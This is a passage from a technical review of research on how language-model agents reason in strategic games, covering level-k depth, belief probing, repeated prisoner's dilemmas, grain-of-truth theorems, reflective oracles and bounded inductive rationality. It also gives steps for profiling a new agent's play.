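The past moves came from a quantal response formula, so the opponent usually made the move for its level but sometimes made another. Zhang and Sarkar used three values of the precision parameter, and the table shows the results for the highest, where the moves were least noisy. They scored a reply as correct only if it was the best response to the opponent's intended move. An agent that maximises its payoff should respond to the whole mixture of moves, and that can lead to a different reply. Applying their formula to a level-5 opponent gives these averages:

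| Game | Intended move, and how often the opponent makes it | Reply scored as correct | Reply with the highest average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 60 (93%) | 58, earning 80.4 | 58, earning 80.4 |
| All-pay auction | 5 (63%) | 6, earning 3.0 | 7, earning 3.9 |
| Nash demand | 15 (49%) | 14, earning 5.5 | 12, earning 8.4 |
| Ring 11–20 | 15 (74%) | 12, earning 19.4 | 20, earning 20.0 |

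In the auction, the most profitable bid is one level above the target bid used for scoring, which is consistent with the finding that 78% to 90% of the models' bids were within one level of the target. In the Nash demand game, the most profitable demand is two levels above the target, so a model that responded well to the moves it saw would score close to zero on both measures.

The same problem arises against the deepest opponents in the modified 11–20 game. Against a level-9 opponent, the reply scored as correct is 50, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 move despite a correct belief. But a level-9 opponent makes its intended move of 52 only about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 earns 68.3 on average, less than the 70 earned by asking for 70.

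Given these calculations, the low scores are weak evidence that the models failed to infer their opponents' depth of reasoning. The calculations don't show, however, that the models found the profitable replies by reasoning about noise. The models failed more clearly against level-0 opponents. They correctly identified the opponent's move but then reasoned several steps further, when they needed only a single best response to it.

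In 66% of these trials, DeepSeek's written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected it to do, compared with only 6% for Sonnet. Every model was more accurate when its reasoning mentioned the opponent's expectations. Sonnet, for example, scored 40% in those trials and 19% in the rest. This doesn't show that such reasoning improves play, because models may reason this way more often when the moves are easier to interpret.

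### Depth in the guessing game

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reviews *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko et al., 2025), which compared frontier models with people in guessing games. The models guessed about 18 and people about 37. In the game where the winning number is two-thirds of the average guess, that number would be about 25 among such people. A guess of 18 would be too low, so the models seem to expect deeper reasoning than people do. It would still be closer than the average human guess, so a model can play better than people even when it imitates them poorly.

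Teo's own experiments used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Larger models generally guessed lower, with two large exceptions. The 32-billion-parameter model guessed 44.44 almost every time. No level of reasoning that starts from 50 produces that guess, but ruling out impossible winning numbers twice does.

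The other exception was the 3-billion-parameter model. Developers often store a model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory. This model guessed about 0.9, close to the equilibrium, with 4 bits per parameter, but 44.5 with 8 bits and 39.2 with 16. In a test of only the 4-bit version, the model would have seemed to reason very deeply.

Teo also varied the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random at higher values. People's guesses form several clusters, but those from each version of Qwen 2.5 mostly formed one, and a higher temperature widened it without adding others. Temperature spreads choices according to the probabilities the model already gives to different words, whatever the payoffs are, so it is different from the precision parameter in quantal response.

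### Do language models defect in the last round?

In Teo's public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one earns the group 1.6 but leaves the contributor 0.6 worse off. A player who cares only about its own tokens has no reason to contribute in the last round or, by backward induction, in any earlier round.

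In the human data that Teo used, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the Qwen models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size. When the prompt identified the last round, the 32-billion-parameter model still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature.

According to Teo's summary of *Large Language Models Converge on Competitive Rationality but Diverge on Cooperation across Providers and Generations* (2026), Affonso ran 25 models through 38 games, and the models switched to defecting in the last round of finite games.

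Teo attributes the difference to Affonso's models being more capable than any version of Qwen 2.5. This is plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways too. Qwen 2.5 came out before training for long reasoning became common, and Teo cites two studies in which models with such training contributed less to public goods. The studies also used different games and prompts, and a model could have memorised the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is a textbook example. Separating these explanations would require testing old and new models on the same game with the same prompt, turning reasoning on and off, and varying the number of rounds.

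Last-round defection is also weaker evidence of deep reasoning than it seems. An agent that carried out full backward induction would defect from the first round. Cooperating until the last round and then defecting is the best response to tit-for-tat, and an agent can find it just by noticing that its opponent can't punish a defection in the last round.

Teo argues that the models recall a level of play that suits the type of game and then stick to it. The evidence is that the 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it did, but its contributions did not depend on the round within a finite game. The same model raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token that the others gave on average, while smaller models responded less. Teo treats this as a sign of greater strategic depth, which is less convincing because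 a player maximising its own tokens would contribute nothing whatever the others gave. The result may only show that the larger model reciprocates more. The study is a working draft on a single model family, so its conclusions may not extend to other agents.

### Losing a correct belief

An agent that reasons deeply enough can still misjudge its opponent. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, tracked how DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, judged its opponents. The model played 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas against five kinds of opponent, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the model was told only that there was a 70% chance of another round, and it saw only the last ten rounds.

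Tirapongprasert and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence of its reasoning with multiple-choice questions about the opponent's strategy and its own next move, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. The table compares the model's answers before and after reasoning.

| Opponent | Correct identification, before → after | Probability of the best move, before → after |
|---|---|---|
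| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat, where it halved the probability that the model chose the best move. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning. In one example, the model was almost certain from about the 50th sentence of its reasoning to the 67th that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat. It then reread an old defection in the record, and within eight sentences it had abandoned that conclusion and was leaning towards defection.

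Defecting is the best response to random play, so a model that defects when it is unsure does well against the random opponent without a correct belief about it. The 88% for grim trigger overstates how well the model plays. Defecting becomes the best response to grim trigger only after the model itself has defected, and the score counts those later defections as correct.

Some of the errors against tit-for-tat were unavoidable given what the model could see. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible record is the same for tit-for-tat, a grim trigger strategy that has already been triggered, and an opponent that always defects. The model can identify tit-for-tat only by cooperating and seeing whether the opponent cooperates in the next round.

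With a 70% chance of each further round, defecting for the rest of the game earns an average of 3.33 points against an opponent that keeps defecting. The model could instead test the opponent by cooperating once, defecting in the next round before it has seen the response, and going back to cooperating if the opponent cooperated. This test earns an average of 6.93 points against tit-for-tat and 2.33 against constant defection, where it loses one point compared with defecting throughout. The test is therefore worthwhile if the probability of tit-for-tat is above about 22%.

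In the last ten rounds against tit-for-tat, the model gave the correct identification an average probability of 43%, but the games fell into two groups, one with high probabilities and one with low. A model that has become sure its opponent always defects has no reason to test that belief by cooperating. It keeps defecting, and each further round of mutual defection seems to confirm its mistake. A planner using tit-for-tat against such an agent could cooperate unprompted to break the cycle.

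Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that models' beliefs also respond less to new moves as a game goes on. They compared how much a model's beliefs changed after each move with how much they should have changed under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities. Llama 3.1 70B's changes were about the right size early on but too small later. By round 10, the match between actual and correct changes had fallen by more than half. The match declined more slowly for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 when they could reason in writing first.

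### Failing to act on a belief

Sobotka and colleagues also asked whether models use their beliefs. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose internal calculations can be inspected. In one set of games, a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent that picked each action with a fixed probability. The prompt gave the payoffs and all past moves.

A language model processes its prompt as long lists of numbers called activations. Using thousands of games, the researchers fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, that predicts the opponent's strategy from the activations just before the model chooses. They call this prediction the model's internal belief, and they compared it with the model's answer when asked directly about the opponent's strategy. The games also included a poker game and a word game with a hidden impostor. Across the games,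 the internal beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones in four of the five comparisons.

To check whether the probe, rather than the model, was doing the inference, the researchers fitted the same kind of formula to the raw payoffs and past moves. This formula estimated the opponent's strategy, which is close to a simple count of past moves, almost as well as the probe on the activations did. But it did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or telling two types of opponent apart, while the probe on the activations did better. The models had therefore computed at least some of this information.

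The models made poor use of their internal beliefs. In about 95% of games, a best response to the internal belief would have earned more than the model's own play. That figure includes games where the model gave the worse action only a small probability, so the size of the loss matters more than how often it occurs. Llama 3.1 70B achieved 34% of the possible improvement over random choice, and best responses to its internal beliefs would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

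Bad beliefs about the opponent can't explain most of these losses. The payoffs were random numbers between 0 and 10, so in about half the games one action was better whatever the opponent did. If the models lost something in 95% of all games, they must have lost something in at least 90% of the games where they didn't need such a belief.

Part of the cause was a bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave the best response to its internal belief a probability above 0.9 when that action was labelled A, but a much lower and widely varying probability when it was labelled B. The bias toward A remained when the researchers reversed the order of the actions. A quantal response model would miss this, because it makes errors depend on how much payoff they lose, not on the actions' labels. A forecaster can account for the bias by adding a fixed bonus for each label to the payoffs in the logit formula.

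Sobotka and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between belief and action in two experiments. In the first, they altered the activations to push a model's belief towards a different opponent strategy. In the repeated games, this moved its choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the second, they wrote the internal belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices much more and reduced the letter bias, but it didn't consistently raise payoffs. They acknowledge that the probe may capture only part of what drives a model's choices, so the weak effect of altering activations doesn't show where the process breaks down, though this limitation doesn't affect the payoff comparison.

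More information about the opponent didn't always help. The models chose the best response less often when the prompt listed the opponent's possible strategies than when it listed only the possible payoffs. With only the payoffs listed, Llama chose the best response 94% of the time, even though the opponent's type was hardest to read from Llama's activations in that case. Llama may have responded directly to the past moves without working out the opponent's type.

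Newer models did better. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing first, showed little letter bias. GPT-5.4 mini was tested without written reasoning. In games with two actions, it could have earned more by acting on its own stated beliefs only 8.5% of the time, but this rose to 28.1% with three actions. An agent that seems to best-respond reliably in the smallest games may therefore need testing in slightly larger ones.

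### Recall or computation

A model that makes the right move may have computed it or recalled it from training. The difference matters for forecasting because a recalled move can be wrong when the payoffs change.

Zhang and Sarkar cite two studies that suggest models recall familiar strategies. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), Nie and colleagues replaced well-known games with randomly generated payoff tables and found that performance fell sharply. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) changed the payoffs of familiar games and found that models kept playing the usual strategy when it was no longer the equilibrium. Teo found that Qwen 2.5 responded to the type of game but not to the round number, which is also consistent with recall.

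The ring game is the best evidence that models compute their moves. The game was new, and its sequence of moves can't be guessed from the first few. Three models found the right level between 71% and 87% of the time, and most of the intermediate steps in their written reasoning were correct. However, the prompt told them how the opponent reasoned and where the reasoning started, so they only had to carry out a procedure. In an unfamiliar payoff table with no such description, a model has to decide what the opponent will do and how far to reason.

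The same model can compute a chain of best responses when the prompt sets one out and fall back on a familiar strategy when it doesn't. A forecaster can check which it is doing by changing a game's name, story and numbers while keeping its rules the same. The agent is computing if its moves follow the new payoffs, but it is more likely recalling a strategy if its moves stay the same when the best response has changed.

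Neither explanation covers every case. A preference for the letter A is a bias, and the model that abandoned tit-for-tat did compute, but misinterpreted its evidence.

### Which agents the evidence covers

| Study | Models | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Sarkar | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro | Four one-shot games |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, gpt-oss 20B; some tests on GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Repeated two-action games, poker, a hidden-identity word game |
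| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
| Teo | Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | Guessing game, public goods game |

More capable models than any of these were available by October 2026. The most detailed evidence about beliefs comes from the weakest models, because researchers need access to a model's activations to study its beliefs. Written reasoning reduced several of the failures in newer models, so a forecaster should expect smaller errors from the strongest agents in simple games, but would need to test the agent in question to learn how much smaller.

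### Profiling a new agent

A forecaster who can run copies of an agent can test the three kinds of failure separately, starting with the simplest.

1. Fix the exact setup: the model version, the number of bits per parameter, the temperature, the prompt and whether the agent reasons in writing. Profile the setup that the planner will actually face.
2. Give the agent games in which one action is better whatever the opponent does. Swap the labels and the order of the actions. Errors here can't come from beliefs about the opponent, and errors that follow a label show a bias.
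3. State the opponent's probabilities outright, in games where the best response depends on them. This tests the step from belief to action. Include games with three or more actions.
4. Replace the stated probabilities with a record of past moves. Ask one copy of the agent to predict the next move and let another copy play, because writing a prediction down can change the choice. Compare the prediction with the record, and the move with the best response to the prediction.
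5. Measure depth in a game that gives each level a different move and has unfamiliar payoffs. Describe the same opponent both in nested sentences and by its level number. Record the payoff lost as well as the level reached.
6. Play repeated games against tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defection. Check whether the agent ever cooperates to test an opponent that has been defecting, and whether it changes its play when the last round comes earlier or later.
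7. Fit a model with a depth, a precision parameter and a bonus for each label to some of the games, and use it to predict the others. If it predicts no better than the agent's average behaviour, use the average.
8. Repeat a few games from each step whenever the developer changes the model or the prompt.

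## When the other agent is predicting you

A planner that predicts an agent by running copies of it assumes that the agent will behave the same way later. This can fail if the agent is also predicting the planner, because each one's move then depends on what it expects the other to do. If the agent expects the planner to act on its forecast, the agent may respond differently, which makes the forecast false.

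Finite-depth models such as level-k avoid this circularity by assuming that each player thinks the others reason less than it does. Without that assumption, it isn't obvious that consistent forecasts exist, or that players with limited computation could find them.

### An offer that no perfect reasoner can handle

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes a choice called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A program picks one of two options. The safe option pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the program, run on this same problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise.

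Suppose the program doesn't randomise, knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and always picks the option worth more. Its code determines its choice, so it knows in advance what it will choose.

- If it is going to choose the safe option, the risky option is worth 1. That is more than 1/2, so it should choose the risky option.
- If it is going to choose the risky option, the risky option is worth 0. That is less than 1/2, so it should choose the safe option.

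Both cases end in a contradiction, so no such program can exist. More computing power wouldn't help, because the contradiction comes from assuming that the program already has complete information. A program with less information can avoid the problem by taking the safe option every time. It then gets 1/2, the most it can get without randomising, because the risky option yields 0 whenever the program takes it.

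Randomising can also remove the contradiction. Suppose the program tosses a coin to choose, and the offer depends on a separate run of the program with its own toss. If the program chooses the safe option with probability *p*, the risky option is worth *p*. When *p* is 1/2, both options are worth 1/2, so the program can know everything about its own behaviour and still have no reason to change it.

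Two agents that predict each other can create the same problem without a contrived offer. In matching pennies, the player who wins when the coins differ wants the other player's prediction to be wrong. If the players are programs that can read each other's code, each may try to run the other to see its move. Each run then starts another run, so neither program finishes.

### When mutual prediction works

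In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who repeat the same game forever can learn to predict each other under certain conditions. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every past move and starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy an opponent might be using. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to its current beliefs, giving less weight to later payoffs.

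The theorem also requires each player's prior to give positive weight to what the other players actually do, a condition called a grain of truth. The players' forecasts of each other then become almost perfect, and their play comes close to an epsilon-equilibrium of the repeated game, for any epsilon greater than zero.

The forecasts improve because Bayes' rule limits how often a player can be badly surprised. Suppose the opponent uses a deterministic strategy, and the player's prior gives that strategy a weight of 1/1,000. Each time the player assigns the opponent's next move a probability below 1/2, the weight on the true strategy more than doubles. The weight can't exceed 1, so this can happen at most nine times. The limit applies only if the prior gives the true strategy some weight, because a weight of 0 stays at 0 whatever the opponent does.

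Play approaches equilibrium because a best response to nearly correct forecasts is nearly a best response to the opponent's actual strategy. The players may still be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that these errors do no harm in Kalai and Lehrer's setting, where some equilibrium always produces nearly the same play. They can do harm when players don't see everything or don't know their payoffs in advance. A player that wrongly believes any change in its behaviour would be disastrous never changes, so it never discovers its mistake.

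Kalai and Lehrer gave an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round and then defect forever, and that any earlier defection will also make the other defect forever. Each player then only has to choose when to defect first, and every choice is a strategy of this same kind. Both players' best responses are therefore among the strategies they consider possible. But that set of strategies is very narrow and leaves out even tit-for-tat.

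Longer lists are harder to complete. Suppose each player considers every program that chooses its move within a million steps. Computing a best response to those programs usually takes more than a million steps, so the best response isn't on the list. Adding it to the opponent's list changes the opponent's beliefs and therefore the opponent's best response, which may now be missing from the first player's list. Meulemans and colleagues point out that these repairs can continue forever. The list has to contain the best responses to its own programs from the start, and finding a large list that does is the grain-of-truth problem.

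Even an agent with unlimited computation can have this problem. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, considers every environment that a computer program could generate. But no program can carry out AIXI's own strategy, so none of its hypotheses describes a world containing another AIXI.

### What Nachbar and Foster and Young ruled out

In 1997, John Nachbar proved that many natural lists of strategies can't solve the problem. His result applies to repeated games in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player who sees the opponent's move first can guarantee more than one who has to move first. Matching pennies qualifies, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't, because defecting is always better in a single round. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known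 Games*, summarise the theorem as saying that no set of strategies can meet all four of these conditions:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- **Caution and symmetry:** if a strategy is in the set, so are simple variations on it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomises, the set contains one that doesn't and that only makes moves to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
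- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

Matching pennies shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose the first player wins when the coins match, and its best response is a deterministic rule. By symmetry, the set also contains a strategy that works out the rule's next move and shows the other side of the coin, so the first player loses to it every round. If the first player had learned to predict that strategy, it could win every round instead. So either it hasn't learned to predict its opponent or it isn't playing a best response.

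Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a different impossibility in 2001. They studied matching pennies with a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, added to each payoff. In this game, the players can't predict each other while also playing best responses, and they don't converge to an equilibrium. A perfectly rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it, and the random amounts make the probability of an exact tie zero. Neither player therefore randomises, but if each could predict the other, the one who was losing would switch.

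This argument depends on the players being perfectly rational. A player who chooses by quantal response randomises even when one move is worth slightly more than another, so randomising doesn't require an exact tie. A forecaster facing such players therefore has less reason to worry about Foster and Young's result than one facing exact maximisers.

### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a type called a reflective oracle in 2015. It answers questions such as "does program *T* output heads with a probability above *p*?", even when *T* consults the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, it may answer at random.

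Without that last rule, a program could create a contradiction by querying the oracle about whether the program will output heads with a probability above 1/2, and then doing the opposite.

| Oracle's answer | What the program does | Is the answer allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Always outputs tails | No, the probability of heads is 0 |
| No | Always outputs heads | No, the probability of heads is 1 |
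| Yes half the time | Outputs heads half the time | Yes, the probability is exactly 1/2 |

In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to build a large set of strategies with a grain of truth. The set contains every strategy that a program with access to the oracle can play, including every computable strategy. A player with beliefs about its opponents can find a best response by asking the oracle which of two moves is worth more. Since a program with access to the oracle can do this, the best response is also in the set. A single strategy in the set can also represent a player's uncertainty about all the others.

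Leike and colleagues proved that players can converge to approximate equilibrium even if they don't know the rules of the game at first. Their players use Thompson sampling, in which they draw one hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then draw again. This makes them explore, whereas an ordinary Bayesian player may decide that exploring is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues extended the work to Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, in which players know the game and play best responses to their beliefs.

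Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply because this set of strategies fails the purity condition. The set contains a strategy that, in round *t*, queries the oracle for what the *t*-th program on a list of all programs would do, then does the opposite. Every program that doesn't randomise therefore differs from this strategy in at least one round.

Foster and Young's result doesn't apply either, because the set-up doesn't allow changing payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle's predictions for programs that never finish are also flexible enough to make two moves worth exactly the same. This is a valid answer to the theorem, but a real agent has no oracle to make its moves exactly equal in value.

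A more serious limitation is that all the players must use the same oracle. Many different reflective oracles exist, and two players with different ones could hold inconsistent beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption critical and hard to justify. They speculate that it might suit members of a shared culture or the parts of a single mind.

### What "limit-computable" guarantees

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and so are strategies that converge to equilibrium. A program can therefore produce a series of approximations that eventually get as close to the right answer as one likes, but it can't compute how close it is at any given time. Wyeth and colleagues call this approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

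Limit-computability is a much weaker property than that of π, which a program can calculate to any accuracy requested. A better comparison is whether a given program will ever stop. A computer can guess "no", run the program, and change its guess to "yes" if the program stops. The guess is eventually right and then never changes. But if it is still "no" after a billion steps, the program might run forever or might stop at the next step. If a computer could calculate how long to wait, it could decide whether any program stops, which is impossible.

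A planner that approximated a reflective oracle in this way would have the same difficulty. After a year of computing, it couldn't tell from the guarantee whether its approximation was excellent or useless. The theorems also give no upper bound on how many rounds the players need to approach equilibrium. They prove that consistent mutual prediction is possible, but they don't provide a method that a planner with a deadline could use.

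### Logical induction

A more practical theory has to specify what an agent should believe before it has finished computing. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a choice between a guaranteed payoff of 0.6 and a payoff equal to the 10<sup>100</sup>-th binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, the agent should work out the digit and take it if it is 1. Nobody can do that, and the sensible choice is presumably the 0.6.

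Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, gives probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the statement is true. Trading programs buy and sell these tickets while another program keeps proving theorems. The prices meet Garrabrant's standard if no trading program that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If no fast program can find a pattern in the distant binary digits of π, the price of a ticket on a digit being 1 must approach 1/2. Otherwise, a program could keep profiting by buying tickets priced below 1/2 or selling tickets priced above it.

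The market can also price statements about itself, such as "the price of this statement is below 1/2". If the price were clearly below 1/2, the statement would be true and traders would buy. If it were clearly above, the statement would be false and they would sell. Over time, the price of such statements settles near 1/2, for much the same reason that a reflective oracle has to answer at random.

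An agent that uses these prices to choose the action with the highest expected payoff can keep false beliefs about actions it never takes. Suppose it wrongly believes that crossing a bridge would be a disaster. It never crosses, so bets about what would happen if it did never pay out, and the false belief can persist. Occasional random actions would solve this, but Garrabrant and Oesterheld's group both think a theory of rationality shouldn't have to require randomising.

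### Bounded inductive rationality

In the theory that Oesterheld and colleagues propose, an agent faces a series of choices with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round it picks an option and estimates the reward it will get, without estimating the value of the options it doesn't pick. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The list might contain every program that runs within a given time limit.

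The agent has to meet two conditions in the long run:

1. **No overestimation.** If *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is the agent's estimate in round *t* and *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is its reward, the average of *e*<sub>*t*</sub> − *r*<sub>*t*</sub> must end up no higher than 0.
2. **Hypothesis testing.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must sometimes follow its recommendation. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if these tests go badly enough. Specifically, the total of reward minus promise over the tests must fall without limit.

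Together, the two conditions force the agent to do well, but either is easy to satisfy alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and no hypothesis can give a higher estimate than an agent that always estimates 1.

Suppose the agent can take either a known amount *x*<sub>*t*</sub> or a distant binary digit of π, with a new amount and a new digit each round. One hypothesis always recommends the known amount and promises exactly *x*<sub>*t*</sub>. Following it always earns the promised amount, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. After that, the agent's estimate must be at least *x*<sub>*t*</sub>. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits average 1/2 in the rounds when the agent tests this hypothesis, the reward exceeds the promise by an average of 0.01 per test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it either. The same is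 true of any promise below 1/2.

The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least the higher of 1/2 and *x*<sub>*t*</sub>. Because it can't overestimate in the long run, it has to earn that much on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the digit when *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is below 1/2 and the known amount when *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is above 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Distant digits of π appear to be unpredictable to fast programs, though nobody has proved this.

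The same reasoning applies to the Simplified Adversarial Offer. A hypothesis that recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 1/2 is always right, so the agent's reward has to average 1/2. The risky option yields 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to choose the safe one almost every time, without having to work out what the risky one would have yielded.

By contrast, regret depends on what other actions would have paid. An agent that always takes the safe option earns 1/2 a round, but the risky option would have paid 1 every time, so its regret is 1/2 a round. If the agent takes each option half the time without randomising, its regret and earnings both fall to 1/4 a round. An agent that can randomise unpredictably can bring its regret down to 0, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should depend on having that ability.

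They also show how to build an agent that meets their conditions. In each round, hypotheses bid for control of the agent. The highest bidder pays the reward it promised and receives the reward the agent actually gets, so a hypothesis that keeps promising too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that shrinks over time but adds up without limit. In one version, the first hypothesis on the list gets 1/*n* in round *n*. That is enough to pay for about seven complete failures in the first thousand rounds and about seven more in the next 999,000, so the agent keeps retesting failed hypotheses, but less and less often.

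This agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Such an agent is therefore never one of the hypotheses it tests. It can still play against another agent like itself, because the conditions require it to learn which actions bring high rewards, but not to have a correct model of its opponent.

### Many possible outcomes

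Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes is possible, for two of these agents playing the same game repeatedly. For any pattern of joint play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action, some pair of agents that meet the conditions will converge to a pattern as close to it as one likes. Any such agent also earns at least the amount it could guarantee itself with a fixed action.

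In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player can guarantee 1 by defecting, but mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Two agents can therefore learn to cooperate, even though each cares only about the current round and so doesn't fear punishment. This can happen if both agents test defection in the same rounds, because each then finds that it earns 1 by defecting and 3 by cooperating.

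The agents can also end up defecting in almost every round, so a forecaster who knows that an agent meets the two conditions still knows very little about whether it will cooperate. The theory does not constrain early rounds either, because an agent can do anything for a finite time and still meet the conditions. It is more useful as a standard for designing a planner than for forecasting an opponent.

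### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues study agents whose hypotheses describe the whole world, including the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and treats each action it takes as evidence about which world it is in. If the other player might be a copy of the agent, the agent's choice is evidence about the other player's choice.

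They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Two identical agents play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns probability α to the other using exactly the same strategy, and probability 1 − α to the other's strategy being an independent draw from the same prior.

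Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating against an independent player, whatever that player does, but 1 less against a copy, because the copy makes the same choice. The agent should therefore cooperate when it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

The agents always make the same move, so each round adds to the evidence that they are copies. Let *m*<sub>*k*</sub> be the prior probability that a randomly drawn strategy would defect in the first *k* rounds against an opponent that also defects. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other is a copy is

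α / [α + (1 − α)*m*<sub>*k*</sub>]

Suppose α is 0.25, half the strategies defect in round 1, and a quarter defect in both of the first two rounds. The probability starts at 25%, and the agents defect. After one round it is 40%, and they defect again. After two rounds it is 57%, so they cooperate in round 3 and every later round.

If α is too small, the agents never start to cooperate, because however long they defect, each still has to allow for the other being an independent player whose strategy is always to defect. If such strategies have a combined prior weight of 0.1, the agents eventually cooperate only if α is above about 9%. With α at 5%, the probability each assigns to the other being a copy never rises above 34%, and they defect forever.

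The outcome therefore depends on α, which the designer chooses. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α because a world with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, and simpler hypotheses deserve more weight. This argument is reasonable for two copies of one program but less convincing for agents from rival developers, who may have deliberately made them different.

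### The objection from causal decision theory

Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose according to what its action would cause. The two players move at the same time, so neither one's choice affects the other's. Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the copy cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the copy defects. On this view, a rational agent defects, even though cooperating would be evidence that the copy cooperates too.

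Meulemans and colleagues use evidential decision theory instead, which tells an agent to choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. Its supporters reply that the causal argument compares outcomes that can't happen, because exact copies never make different moves, and that cooperating copies earn 2 each while defecting copies earn 1. Defenders of causal decision theory can accept that cooperators earn more. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that if someone predicts irrational behaviour and rewards it, irrational people will do well, but this doesn't make their behaviour rational. A causal decision theorist could consistently advise a programmer to build cooperating agents while still holding that each agent, at the moment of choice, would gain by defecting.

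Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for their choice, but neither settles this dispute. The first is that evidential reasoning allows more cooperation, which a causal decision theorist would regard as a benefit of making the wrong choice. The second is that current AI models learn correlations and don't easily distinguish them from causation. That is a reason to expect some agents to reason evidentially, but not to think that they should.

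A forecaster can study how an agent behaves without settling which choice is rational. Let *x* be the agent's estimate of the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *y* its estimate if the agent defects. With these payoffs, cooperating is worth 2*x* and defecting is worth 1 + 2*y*, so an evidential reasoner cooperates when *x* − *y* is above 1/2. A causal reasoner uses the same probability for both and always defects. The forecaster can tell the agent in some runs that it is playing an exact copy of itself and in others that it is playing a stranger, then compare how often it cooperates. The forecaster also needs to allow for randomness, since two copies of a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, which brings *x* and *y* closer together.

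### Planning against an agent that adapts

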